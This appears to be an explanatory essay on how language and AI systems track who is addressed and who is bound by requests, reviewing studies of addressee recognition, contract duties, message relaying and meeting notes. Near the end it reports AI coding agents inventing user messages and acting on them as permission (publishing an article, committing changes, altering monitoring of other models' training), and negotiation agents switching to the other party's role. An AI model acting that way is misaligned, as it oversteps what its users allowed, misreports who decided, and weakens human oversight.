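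The endings are also alike in other ways. None of them allows a tense marker, for example, and a Korean word for "and" that joins only clauses of the same type can join a command to a promise. Pak and colleagues conclude that commands, promises and proposals belong to a single type of clause and differ in whose list they change. Searle tried to merge requests and promises into one class of speech act but couldn't, though in Korean grammar they come fairly close to forming one class.

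Even Korean doesn't always mark the difference. In casual conversation, speakers can use the same ending, -e or -a, for every type of clause, so the listener has to rely on context. The ending -la shows that the addressee is to buy lunch, but not which of several people the speaker is addressing.

In *A syntactic analysis of interpretive restrictions on imperative, promissive, and exhortative subjects*, Zanuttini, Pak and Portner (2012) argue that the fact that a command tells the addressee to bring something about is not enough to explain why the addressee is its subject. If "Close the ticket" only meant "see to it that the ticket gets closed", English speakers should also be able to say "The table be clean!" to mean "see to it that the table is clean". They can't, although they can say "Let the table be clean", which sounds old-fashioned. Speakers of Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal,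 do use the literal equivalent of "The table be clean!", so its meaning is not what rules it out in English.

Their explanation is that an imperative contains a silent element with the grammatical features of "you", and that the subject has to agree with it. This explains why "Everyone wash yourself!" is grammatical and "Everyone washed yourself" is not. It also explains how a parent can say, "Kids, Mary wash yourself, John take the dog for a walk!" The parent addresses all the children and uses each name to pick out one of them to act.

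Alice could divide the work in the same way by writing, "Bob close the ticket, Carol call the customer." If she wrote "Somebody close the ticket", that person would have to be one of the people she was addressing. The imperative therefore rules out a colleague outside the conversation, and normally Alice herself, but it doesn't show whom she is addressing.

When a request has several addressees, their to-do lists need to distinguish actions each person must do from actions that only need doing once. "Wash yourself", said to several children, gives each child something to do, but a ticket only needs closing once. If Alice asks all three people to close it, the action could go on each person's list, and the other two should cross it off as soon as one of them has done it. Having the action on his list does not by itself bind Bob. As with other requests, he is obliged to Alice to close the ticket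 only if he accepts or his role already requires him to do what she asks.

### Four ways to ask for a closed ticket

Alice could have written "Someone should close the ticket", "The ticket must be closed" or "Can you close the ticket?" The table shows what an assistant can and can't tell from the wording of each message.

| Message | What the words settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Close the ticket | The performer is someone Alice is addressing | Whether she is addressing Bob, Carol, the assistant or all of them |
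| Someone should close the ticket | One performer is enough | Who it is, whether it could be Alice or an outsider, and whether she is asking anyone to do it now |
| The ticket must be closed | The result that is necessary | Who should bring it about, and whether Alice is giving an instruction or reporting a rule |
| Can you close the ticket? | The question is about an addressee | Which addressee, whether "you" is one or several, and whether Alice wants an action or an answer |

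"Someone should close the ticket" resembles "Somebody close the ticket", but the first is a statement, so "someone" doesn't have to be an addressee. Alice might be thinking aloud before closing it herself. "Someone" also normally means a person, and it is unclear whether she would count the assistant as one.

"The ticket must be closed" is a passive without a "by" phrase, so it leaves out who should close the ticket. It can still create an obligation. Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, give the example of a lecturer who tells a class, "The assignment must be in my mailbox by noon." The lecturer mentions neither the students nor anything they have to do, but the students now have to hand in their work. Linguists call this a performative use of "must", because the speaker creates the obligation by speaking. A student who said the same words to another student would only be reporting what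 the lecturer wanted.

Each of the lecturer's students has written an assignment, so they know who has to hand in which one. Nothing similar connects the ticket to Bob, Carol or the assistant, unless the ticketing system lists one of them as its owner. The assistant would also need to know whether Alice has the authority to give the instruction or is just quoting a company policy.

"Can you close the ticket?" is usually a request, like "Can you pass the salt?" Pak and colleagues leave such sentences out of their grammatical analysis because they assume the explanation is pragmatic, that is, based on how people use the sentence. The question is more likely to be meant literally when Alice asks an AI assistant than when she asks a colleague, because she may want to know whether the assistant has permission to close tickets.

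For *Machines Getting with the Program* (2019), Cho, Moon and colleagues built a set of about 50,000 Korean questions and commands, many of them indirect, and paired each with its core content. In their English example, "why don't you just call the police" becomes "to call the police". Because Korean speakers often drop the subject, they labeled the omitted subject as the speaker, the addressee, both, neither or unknown. The last label is sensible because without it annotators would have to guess, and a model trained on the data would learn to guess too.

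All four messages would be much clearer if Alice sent them to the assistant privately. With "Close the ticket", she would then be asking the assistant to close it. The request is ambiguous in the group because Bob and Carol are also present, so an assistant in a group needs to recognize whom a speaker is addressing.

### Recognizing the addressee

Most research on this question tests models on conversations between people, in which nobody asks the model to do anything. The results show how well models identify who the speaker is addressing or inviting to speak, so we can only infer that an agent with the same weakness would take on the wrong tasks. The addressee also isn't always the person who should act. If Alice tells Bob "Carol needs to close the ticket", she is addressing Bob, but Carol should close it.

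Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, recorded groups of three people discussing in Japanese which city could replace Tokyo as the capital. They labeled 387 turns by whether the speaker had addressed a particular person as the next speaker or left the next turn open to anyone. In 75 turns, about a fifth, the speaker addressed a particular person. GPT-4o received a transcript with the five previous turns and had to choose either one of the participants or "anyone".

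GPT-4o identified the addressee correctly in 80.9% of turns. A program that always answered "anyone" would have scored 80.6% (the majority-class baseline), getting just one fewer turn right. The counts that Inoue and colleagues report imply that, in the 75 turns addressed to a particular person, GPT-4o named the right person 9 times, answered "anyone" 60 times and named the wrong person 6 times. An assistant with this record would miss most of the remarks addressed to it.

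One turn that GPT-4o got right ended with a question to a participant by name. In one that it got wrong, the speaker's words gave little indication of who was being addressed, but the speaker was looking at the addressee. Inoue and colleagues therefore added a label for where each speaker was looking, which a program estimated from the video. Accuracy fell to 75.2%. GPT-4o now found 12 of the 75 addressed turns, but it also named a particular person in 33 turns that were open to anyone, up from 8. The estimates may have been poor, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-4o is bad at using gaze information.

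### How well people do

People also find this task hard. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on recordings of four English speakers in design meetings. For each utterance, the possible answers were one of the four participants, the group, or nobody in particular. The models also received the speaker's identity.

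On the full set of 4,051 utterances, always answering "the group" was right 47.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the video, audio and transcript, scored 55.7%. A support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, scored 56.4% after training on other meetings from the set. Its only inputs were the current and previous speakers and a few facts about the sentence, such as its length and whether it contained "you".

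Twelve people did the same task on a subset of 347 utterances. A video of the meeting stopped after each utterance, and they chose the addressee before it continued. They were right 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini and 28.4% for always answering "the group". Gemini beats that baseline by much more here than on the full set, mostly because speakers in the subset addressed individuals more often, so "the group" was right less often.

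The twelve people were not native English speakers, although they used English at work, and native speakers might have done better. They also heard at most five minutes of the conversation before each utterance. But even the trained annotators who produced the original labels had agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of roughly 0.45 to 0.56), so some of the "mistakes" by people and models are probably reasonable readings that differ from the annotators' choice.

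Gemini relied mainly on the transcript. Its score on the subset fell from 61.4% to 38.3% without the earlier part of the conversation, but only to 59.6% without sound and video. This is fairly encouraging for an assistant in a text channel, which has no sound or video. However, an assistant that sees only the latest message is at a serious disadvantage.

Larger models are not always better at this. Qwen3-32B scored 47.3%, slightly below the baseline and five points below the smaller Qwen3-14B. It tended to pick an individual when the speaker was addressing the group. In the ticket example, an assistant with this tendency would conclude that Alice meant Bob when she meant anyone who was free.

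### Following the speaker's gaze

Speakers usually look at the person they are addressing, so a test with ordinary recordings can't show whether a model weighs several cues or just follows the speaker's gaze. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, October 2026) distinguished these possibilities by using conversations written for a virtual room, where the researchers could choose which way each speaker faced. Two characters shared the room with an AI agent, which had to decide after each turn whether to respond or stay silent.

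Most of the 1,200 turns had a clear addressee. On those, qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 were right about 99% of the time. The third model tested, nemotron3, responded every time someone addressed it, but it also misread and responded to 61.9% of the turns that were clearly for the other person. For example, it often answered when one character said to the other, "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones."

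The other 320 turns were deliberately ambiguous. A program assigned half to the agent and half to the other character, and a language model then wrote a sentence for each turn that didn't reveal the assignment. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The speaker faced the assigned addressee in 200 of these turns and the other possible addressee in 120. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers told the models which way the speaker was facing.

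| Model | Facing the addressee, before | Facing the addressee, after | Facing the other, before | Facing the other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.6 | 56.0% | 99.5% | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.0% | 96.5% | 62.5% | 11.7% |

In the terms used for pronouns, these sentences are open, because the words alone don't identify the assigned addressee. When four people tried to identify it from the words of 35 ambiguous turns, they were right 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. The only clear cue was the direction of the speaker's head, and qwen3.6 followed it. Its score of 9.2% therefore reflects how often a reasonable guess was wrong, and doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the sentences.

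Over all 320 ambiguous turns, the cue still raised qwen3.6's correct answers from 178 to 210, even though the speaker was facing the wrong way in more than a third of those turns. That is probably far more often than in real conversations. The models seem to have trusted the cue more than people would. The same four people were right 71.6% of the time when they saw a line of text about the speaker's direction on 25 other turns where it pointed to the right addressee.

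Al-Ratrout and colleagues then warned qwen3.6 that speakers sometimes look away from the person they are addressing, and told it to rely on the conversation when the cues conflicted. It still went by where the speaker was looking in 81.7% of the conflicting turns, but the conversation gave it little else to rely on. Asking who was meant might have been better, but the test didn't allow it.

The cue also changed which mistakes qwen3.6 made. The published rates imply that, over all 1,200 turns, it missed about 61 turns meant for it, down from about 142, but responded to about 53 meant for the other person, up from about 6. An unnecessary answer in a conversation is only a small nuisance, but an agent that closes a ticket Alice had asked Bob to check first may do more harm than one that misses a request.

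A text channel doesn't show which way a speaker is facing, but a reply thread may give a similar cue. If Alice writes "Close the ticket" as a reply to Bob's message, she is probably speaking to Bob, though she may have just pressed the nearest reply button. The study did not test this. Its models were fairly small and answered without writing out any reasoning, so frontier models may weigh such cues better.

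### What social roles add

People often address others by role, as in "Could the account manager close the ticket?", and a model can't interpret that without information about who has the role. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (November 2026), Jin, Yen and colleagues tested four models on scripts from Chinese and English television dramas. The models had to name everyone a character was addressing, and an answer counted as an exact match only if it named all of those people and no one else.

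Each model did the task three times. The first time it received only the dialogue and the list of participants. The second time it also received each person's rank relative to the others (superior, peer or inferior), and the third time it received their specific relationships, such as parent or colleague. On the 8,978 Chinese utterances, GPT-5 mini's exact-match score rose from 73.2% to 79.3% with the ranks and 79.5% with the relationships. The other three models gained about 1 to 3 points.

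Relationships helped most, as one would expect, on utterances that referred to the addressee by role, where three of the four models gained 7 to 8 points. Those models also gained 4 to 7 points on utterances that mentioned someone other than the addressee, which were the hardest kind for every model. An office example is "Carol's ticket is still open", which names Carol but may be meant for Bob. Most utterances contained neither kind of reference. In 71% of the Chinese ones, the speaker either addressed someone without naming them or didn't refer to any participant at all.

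On the English scripts, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B improved from 64.2% to about 72%. Jin and colleagues worked out the relationships between characters in these scripts from fan sites and episode guides, so that part of the data is less reliable. Television characters also speak more tidily than people in meetings, and writers usually make sure the audience can tell who is talking to whom.

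In the same study, the models took the part of each participant in turn and judged whether that person could plausibly speak next. On the English scripts, gpt-oss-120b answered yes for 99.7% of the people who did speak next and for 99.5% of those who didn't. Many of the yes answers for people who didn't speak next aren't wrong, because several people can plausibly speak next in a conversation. But an assistant that used this judgment to decide whether to respond would respond to almost everything.

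### Address in degrees

All of these tests score a model against one correct answer, though that answer can include several people. Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, argue that speakers often address several people to different degrees. They had three annotators label 3,078 turns from an enlarged version of the Japanese recordings that Inoue and colleagues had used. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (another measure of agreement, on the same scale as alpha). All three chose different labels for 134 turns.

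In an example from Mori and colleagues about a trip to Tokyo, C asks what the group was supposed to do there, and B asks whether there was anything they were supposed to do. A looks at C and says "Shopping", which answers both questions. Two annotators decided that A was addressing C, and the third chose everyone. Mori and colleagues think both labels are partly right, because A was speaking mainly to C and partly to B.

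They give each of the two listeners in a turn a level of address between 0 and 1, written θ₁ and θ₂. Every label has a matching point v. "The first listener" is (1, 0), "the second listener" is (0, 1), "everyone" is (1, 1) and "no one" is (0, 0). The probability that annotator j gives turn i the label c is proportional to

exp(α_jc − λ_c ‖θ_i − v_c‖²)

An annotator is thus more likely to choose a label whose point is close to the turn's true levels. The term α_jc accounts for annotators who favor a particular label, and λ_c sets how quickly a label becomes less likely as its point gets farther from those levels. The researchers estimated the levels for every turn from the annotators' labels.

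They then checked these levels against what the listeners did. Listeners with higher levels were more likely to speak next, looked at the speaker longer and made more small responses such as "uh-huh". The levels predicted all three better than a yes-or-no label from a majority vote. The advantage was clearest for gaze and small for the "uh-huh" responses.

This is decent evidence that a majority vote discards useful information, but weaker evidence that address comes in degrees. A level of 0.6 could mean that the speaker partly addressed Bob, or that the annotators couldn't tell whether the speaker addressed him. Under either interpretation, the level would predict Bob's behavior better than a plain yes or no. The two cases call for different responses from an assistant, since asking "Did you mean me?" helps if it is unsure whether Alice was addressing it, but not if she was partly addressing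 it. A degree of address also doesn't translate into a degree of obligation. If Alice asks mainly Bob and partly Carol to close the ticket, Carol isn't obliged to do a fixed share of the work.

The argument affects scoring, whichever interpretation is right. If the only correct label for A's answer, "Shopping", is C, a model that outputs "everyone" gets the same zero as a model that outputs "B". Scoring each listener separately is fairer. All three annotators included C among the addressees and one also included B, so the targets are 1 for C and 0.33 for B. The sum of squared errors, where lower is better, is then 0.11 for "C", 0.44 for "everyone" and 1.44 for "B". This uses simple shares of the votes instead of Mori and colleagues' estimated levels, but the order of the three answers seems right.

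A test could also report results for clear and disputed turns separately. Mori and colleagues cite a 2026 study of next-speaker prediction in which a model scored above 0.9 out of 1 on turns with one identifiable next speaker. That suggests models can do well on clear cases, and that a single average over all turns mixes real errors with turns on which people also disagree.

### Duties in contracts

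Contract drafters have good reason to avoid sentences like "The ticket must be closed", and they usually name the party who has to act. A reader still needs to know which party's perspective to take. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant, the bound party, and an entitlement for the landlord, the party owed.

Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, turned this into a test called LexDeMod. It contains 7,092 sentences from 23 leases, with a separate copy of each sentence for every party it mentions. For each copy, an annotator decided whether the sentence gave that party an obligation, an entitlement, a prohibition or a permission, or stated that the party had no obligation or no entitlement. A sentence could do several of these or none.

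The word "shall" made up 44.6% of the expressions that signaled a duty or right, but on its own it is a poor guide to which type is meant because it appeared with nearly all of them. The table shows how often different methods got every label right for a given sentence and party.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common label for each party | 34.4% |
| Handwritten rules based on words and grammar | 56.2% |
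| RoBERTa-large without being told the party | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large told the party | 76.7% |

Sancheti and colleagues further trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on the leases. Current models are far more capable, so its 76.7% is mainly of historical interest. The drop to 49.5% is still instructive, because a model that isn't told whether it is reading for the tenant or the landlord has to give the same answer for both, although the correct answers often differ. A test consisting only of the question "Does this sentence contain an obligation?" also fails to distinguish between the parties.

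The trained model seems to have learned what tenants and landlords typically owe, as well as how to read the sentences. In the leases, tenants had more obligations than landlords and fewer permissions. When Sancheti and colleagues tried the model on employment contracts, its accuracy was 48.7%. They then retrained it with random placeholders instead of the parties' names, so that it couldn't rely on the word "tenant", and accuracy there rose to 64.7%. On rental agreements, where knowing about tenants is useful, accuracy fell slightly, from 73.2% to 70.4%.

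Roles can therefore mislead a model as well as help it. Information about who was a parent or a boss helped GPT-5 mini find the addressee in television scripts, where people mostly behave as their roles suggest. In a contract, a tenant often most needs to find the unusual clause that makes the landlord pay for something, and a model that relies on what landlords normally owe may misread it.

LexDeMod covers only sentences that name a party. Sancheti and colleagues assumed that other sentences don't give any particular party a duty or right, which is true of general rules but not of every passive sentence. "The rent shall be paid by the first of each month" names neither the tenant nor the landlord, yet in an ordinary lease it obliges the tenant to pay. A reader can work that out from the rest of the lease, but Bob, Carol and the assistant may have no similar context for working out who should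 close the ticket.

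## Reporting, relaying and keeping track of who said what

Alice could settle who closes the ticket by writing to the assistant, "Ask Bob if he'll do it." The assistant must relay her question to Bob and his answer to her without changing who would owe what to whom. This can go wrong even if every sentence is clear, because "I" and "you" refer to different people when somebody else says them.

### Changing the pronouns but not the bound party

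Suppose Alice tells the assistant, "Tell Bob I'll bring the keys." If the assistant writes to Bob in its own name, it should write, "Alice says she'll bring the keys." The "I" becomes "she", but Alice is still the one bound and Bob the one owed. If Alice instead says, "Ask Bob if he'll bring the keys," the assistant has to change "he" to "you". Nobody is bound yet, but if Bob says yes, he will owe it to Alice to bring them.

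| Alice's instruction | Correct message to Bob | Wrong message to Bob | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Bob I'll bring the keys | Alice says she'll bring the keys | I'll bring the keys | The assistant seems to be bound instead of Alice |
| Ask Bob if he'll bring the keys | Alice asks if you'll bring the keys | Alice asks if he'll bring the keys | Alice seems to be asking about another man, so Bob may not realize that she wants him to bring them |

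An assistant can get this right in two steps. It first works out who each pronoun refers to in the original, so "I" is Alice and "he" is Bob. It then chooses the word that refers to the same person in the new message, which is "I" for the sender, "you" for the recipient, and a name or "he", "she" or "they" for anyone else. The same steps turn Bob's reply, "Sure, I'll bring them", into "Bob says he'll bring them." Whoever is bound in the original should still be bound in the new version. If the message came from Alice's own account, "I'll bring the keys" would be correct, because she would be the sender.

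Relaying can also hide an ambiguity. If Alice writes, "Sam has the van today. Ask Bob if he'll bring the keys", "he" could be Sam or Bob. The assistant has to choose between "you" and "Sam" when it asks Bob, and Bob can't tell from the question that the original was ambiguous. "Tell Bob we'll bring the keys" is harder to relay, because "Alice says they'll bring the keys" sounds as if Alice isn't one of the people bringing them. Quoting her exact words would be safer, since Bob could then see the "we" and ask who it includes.

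"Alice says she'll bring the keys" can report Alice's plan or deliver her promise. If Alice mentioned the plan to Carol, and Carol told Bob on her own initiative, Alice hasn't promised Bob anything. When the assistant says the same words to Bob because Alice told it to, it delivers her promise. Bob can't tell which it is from the wording, so the assistant might do better to write, "Alice asked me to tell you that she'll bring the keys."

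### Voice assistants in 2020

Early voice assistants often cut the message out of the command and sent it on unchanged, so "tell Bob I love him" reached Bob as "I love him". Lee, Zu and colleagues (2020), in *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants*, tried to fix this for Amazon's Alexa. Crowd workers and Amazon staff invented realistic commands and wrote what the assistant should tell the recipient, producing 46,565 examples.

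The researchers assumed that an ambiguous "he" or "she" always meant the recipient. This was probably right most of the time, but it gave a single answer to sentences that could be read more than one way. A system trained on these examples would learn to pick Bob over Sam and be scored as correct.

Their first system used handwritten rules. It sorted messages into statements, yes-or-no questions, other questions and requests, and a parser found the subject and the verb. The rules then changed the word order and pronouns, corrected the verb, and added an opening such as "Teresa asks if". For example, "Text Will to grab some apples on his way home" became "Teresa asks you to grab some apples on your way home." Will is the understood subject of "grab" in both versions, although the second addresses him as "you".

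The other systems learned the conversion from the examples. The CopyNet systems could copy words directly from the command, while T5 was a general language model with 220 million parameters. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human-written version, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rules scored 46.6, the best CopyNet system 63.7 and T5 63.8. People who checked a small sample judged 98% of T5's messages and 94% of CopyNet's faithful to the original.

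The learned systems' typical error was adding or dropping rare but important words, which distorted the message. Early in training, one system turned a question about whether Bob was from Germany into one about whether he was going. Lee and colleagues saw these distortions as the main disadvantage of learned systems compared with rule-based ones, which tended to sound robotic.

BLEU scores a message by its word overlap with a human-written version, so it is a poor measure of whether the same person is still bound. If the human-written version is "Alice says she'll bring the keys", five of the six words in the wrong message "Alice says you'll bring the keys" match it. Only four of the seven words match in "Alice is going to bring the keys", which is correct. A system could therefore score higher by giving Alice's duty to the recipient than by rephrasing her promise.

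T5 was far smaller than today's models, so current models can probably convert most single messages correctly. Lee and colleagues also gave their systems the names of the sender and recipient, but software that takes meeting notes has to identify the speaker before it can tell who "I" refers to.

### Who gets the task in meeting notes

Meeting software often ends its notes with a list of tasks and their owners. To do this from a recording, it has to separate the voices, match each voice to a name, write down the words and decide who took on what. A mistake at any of these steps can put the wrong name next to a task.

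In *OSynth* (2026), Porada, Tripathi and colleagues at Otter.ai, which makes meeting-notes software, measured how often this happens. Real meetings rarely come with a reliable record of who owned each task, so the researchers used Claude models to invent 160 organizations with staff, projects, emails and a total of 2,126 meetings. They then turned the meeting scripts into 570 hours of synthetic speech. The scripts and task lists come from the same underlying record, so the researchers know who owns each task.

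The researchers tested two sets of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on 238 of the meetings. The table shows how often the models named the right owner as the researchers gave them more information.

| Information available | OpenAI models | Google models |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also the system's own notes from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also voice samples, staff names, slides and emails | 69.0% | 63.0% |

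The two columns aren't comparable, because the OpenAI models got partial credit for part of a name, while the Google models had to match the name exactly. A system given only the audio may have no way to learn that Devon's surname is Ashby. The 6.9% therefore probably reflects missing names more than how well the Google models worked out who had agreed to do what.

The published examples also suggest that knowing people's names and voices helps. With only the audio, the OpenAI system gave Darren's task to "Ryan", though nobody by that name was at the meeting, and one of Devon's tasks to "Bevan". When it could use its earlier notes, it gave that task to "Devin". With the staff list and voice samples, it named both men correctly.

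Porada and colleagues tested voice samples and written material separately for the OpenAI models on a smaller set of 50 meetings. Without either, the system named the right owner 52.4% of the time. Voice samples alone raised this to 69.8%, written material alone to 75.2%, and both together to 79.2%. In the main test, the share of wrongly transcribed words fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%. A transcript with only slightly fewer wrong words can therefore lead to much better task lists, because the lists depend heavily on a few names.

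The meetings are synthetic, so the figures may not carry over to real ones. In the researchers' own test, people shown an invented transcript beside a real one picked out the invented one 56.3% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. But the synthetic voices sound somewhat as if they are reading aloud. The researchers also tried the Google models on eight real meetings, but scored only the summaries, not the task owners.

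### Wrong speaker or wrong reading?

Suppose Marcus says "I'll handle it" in a meeting, and the transcription software labels that line with Simone's name. A language model that then assigns the task to Simone has interpreted the transcript correctly. Training it to interpret promises better wouldn't help, because the error is in the transcript.

A model makes an error of interpretation when the labels are right but it still picks the wrong person. In one OSynth meeting, Marcus, the head of engineering, talks to Simone, one of his engineers, about work that Devon is doing. Simone says that a prospective customer is "pulling on him". The official task list includes handling Devon's competing priorities so that he can concentrate on this work. That task belongs to Marcus, although the only colleague it names is Devon, who isn't at the meeting. A system that looked for the nearest name would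 wrongly assign the task to Devon.

*OSynth* doesn't report how many wrong owners each kind of error caused. Speaker labelling errors probably still cause many of them even when the models have all the information, because the OpenAI system gave the same person the same name across meetings only 47.6% of the time. Running the models on correct transcripts with the correct speakers would show which errors come from interpretation.

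The instructions to the models may also have caused some errors. The researchers asked who was responsible for each task and told the model to "use the speaker name if mentioned". They presumably meant the responsible person's name, but read literally, the instruction favors whoever is speaking, which is right for "I'll send it" and wrong for "Devon, can you send it?"

In an older study, *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), models such as GPT-3.5 summarized meetings from written transcripts, so they didn't have to recognize voices. People marked nine types of error in 200 summaries. One type, "coreference", includes failing to work out which participant a phrase refers to and crediting a statement to the wrong person. The reported scores imply that 19% of the summaries had a coreference error, compared with 62% for hallucination and about 80% for each of two kinds of omission.

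The 19% doesn't measure how often notes name the wrong task owner, because the category also covers confusion about things other than people, and some ownership errors might be counted elsewhere. A summary that leaves out the owner might count as an omission, and one that makes up an owner as a hallucination. The models are also out of date. Still, the result shows that summaries can mix up the participants even when no software has to recognize a voice.

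Kirstein and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the errors. In the best set-up, it correctly judged whether a summary had a coreference error 91.5% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 81% of the time, so this result is good but less impressive than it looks. Its false alarms typically came from loosely structured conversations in which several people said similar things. A human reader would also have trouble remembering who had agreed to what in such conversations.

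### When an agent slips into the other side's role

An agent can also lose track of which side it is on. Suppose Dana's assistant is messaging a hotel's assistant to book her a room, and writes, "We'll hold the room for you until six." Only the hotel can make that promise, so Dana's assistant has spoken as if it worked for the hotel.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied this kind of failure, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and imitates the other agent. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations. In most of them, a customer's agent negotiated with a seller's agent over a car, a hotel room or industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions, and the two shared only their messages. GPT-4o then read the completed conversations and judged whether either agent had switched roles. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample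 of 150.

In the negotiations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the situation. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed often in all three settings, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10% on average. The customer's agent switched roles more often than the seller's, and the researchers suggest this is because models may have seen more training text written from a company's side. Two small Llama models echoed less than many larger models, so size doesn't explain the differences.

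The mistake usually came late, at about the eighth turn on average, so it is easy to miss in a short test. It is also easy to miss in the results, because 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. In one example, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

Reasoning helped only a little. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success helped somewhat, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still had an echoing rate of at least 64% with every version of the instructions.

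The most effective change was to make the agents fill in two fields in every message, one for their role and one for the text. The rate was then 9%. This test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble combining tools with the required format. One of the Gemini models had the highest rate, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the averages of 33% and 38%.

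Shekkizhar and colleagues counted role changes, not promises, so their study doesn't show how often an agent made a commitment that was the other side's to make. Some agents probably did, because talking like a seller often involves making offers. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and the large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that newer models may do better.

### When an agent credits its own instruction to the user

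In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst typos in an article he was about to publish. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it told him that he had written the message (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*).

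"Please deploy" is unambiguous. The agent understood what to do and who should do it, and was wrong only about who had asked. Since Dwyer hadn't made the request, the agent didn't owe him a deployment, and he could have been blamed for a decision he never made. In a milder case, the agent asked him whether to continue a flight search and then answered, apparently on his behalf, that the results were enough.

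Other users have described similar incidents. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that were monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, an agent would write itself a message labelled as coming from a human, sometimes with an instruction to change how it was monitoring, and then follow it. The examples involved Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In another case, described in the comments, the agent asked whether to save some changes, answered its own question with "Yes, please commit", and started work. When the user said he hadn't typed that, the agent accepted the correction and stopped, unlike Dwyer's agent.

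A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each participant's turn starts and ends. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles this text and normally stops the model when its turn is over, then waits for the user. When a model takes its own words for the user's, there are two main explanations. Either the harness put the model's words into a user's turn by mistake, or the model went on to write the user's next turn itself and then treated it as real.

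In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the model so confidently attributed those messages to him. But the model's confidence isn't strong evidence for this explanation, because a model that had written the user's turn itself might attribute it to the user just as confidently.

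He later added an update with reasons for doubt. People had reported similar behavior in other programs and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website, and it seemed to happen more often when a conversation was close to the model's maximum length. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a May 2026 report on the forum of Cursor, a different coding tool, also makes a fault specific to Claude Code less likely. In it, a user describes an agent, also running Claude Opus 4.7, that offered several options and then acted on a message choosing option B, which the user hadn't sent.

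The rarity of the reports is also some evidence against a simple software bug, which would probably affect many more conversations. But some software faults appear only under unusual conditions, and Dwyer points out that people may notice the problem only when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. Both explanations can also be true, if the model writes a false user's turn and the harness fails to catch it. The exact text that passed between the harness and the model would help show what happened, but most of the users who reported these cases had only what appeared on their screens.

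In April 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of a wider decline in Claude Code's quality. One cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that as it worked it remembered less and less of why it was doing what it was doing. According to the company, this produced the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that people had reported. Human and automated reviews had missed the bug, so the harness can evidently damage a model's record of a conversation without anyone noticing. But forgetting the reasons for a decision isn't the same as believing that the user made it, so the bug doesn't obviously explain the invented messages.

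These reports can't show how common the problem is, since people who never had it had no reason to write about it. It still deserves attention because a model could treat a message it invented as permission. One commenter on LessWrong worried that a model under pressure to pass a test could imagine a user who allows it to skip the test, and would then see no conflict between cheating and doing as it was told. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, a rule that an agent must ask before acting offers less protection than it seems to.

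### Several people in one user's turn

Most chat systems have only one kind of turn for people, so when Alice, Bob and Carol share an assistant, the software usually puts all their messages into a single user's turn, with their names written in the text. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that end up dealing with several people. One risk it describes is that the assistant treats what somebody else says as the main user's input. If Bob says "I'll pay for the room" near Alice's assistant, it might record the promise as Alice's.

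Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. Their test, MUSES-Bench, covers following conflicting instructions from people of different rank, protecting confidential information, and arranging meetings. Because none of the systems they used had a separate turn type for each person, they marked speakers with "says" after the name, a colon after the name, or tags around each message.

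The choice of format made little difference compared with the choice of model. However, the researchers compared the formats only in the part about confidential information, where the model has to match a name against a list of people with access. A model uses the label differently when it decides who is bound by "I'll send it", and the format might matter more there. All three formats also put the name in ordinary text, so Alice could type a line that looks as if it came from Bob. The result shows that the punctuation is unimportant for this task, but not whether separate turns for Alice and Bob would work better.

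The number of speakers had mixed effects. In the confidentiality test, the researchers compared group conversations with one-on-one conversations between a person and the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the information less well in groups, while GPT-5.2 protected it better. GPT-5.2 revealed some of the information in about 32% of one-on-one conversations with people who had no right to it, but never in a group. All four models compared were better at helping people who had access in one-on-one conversations.

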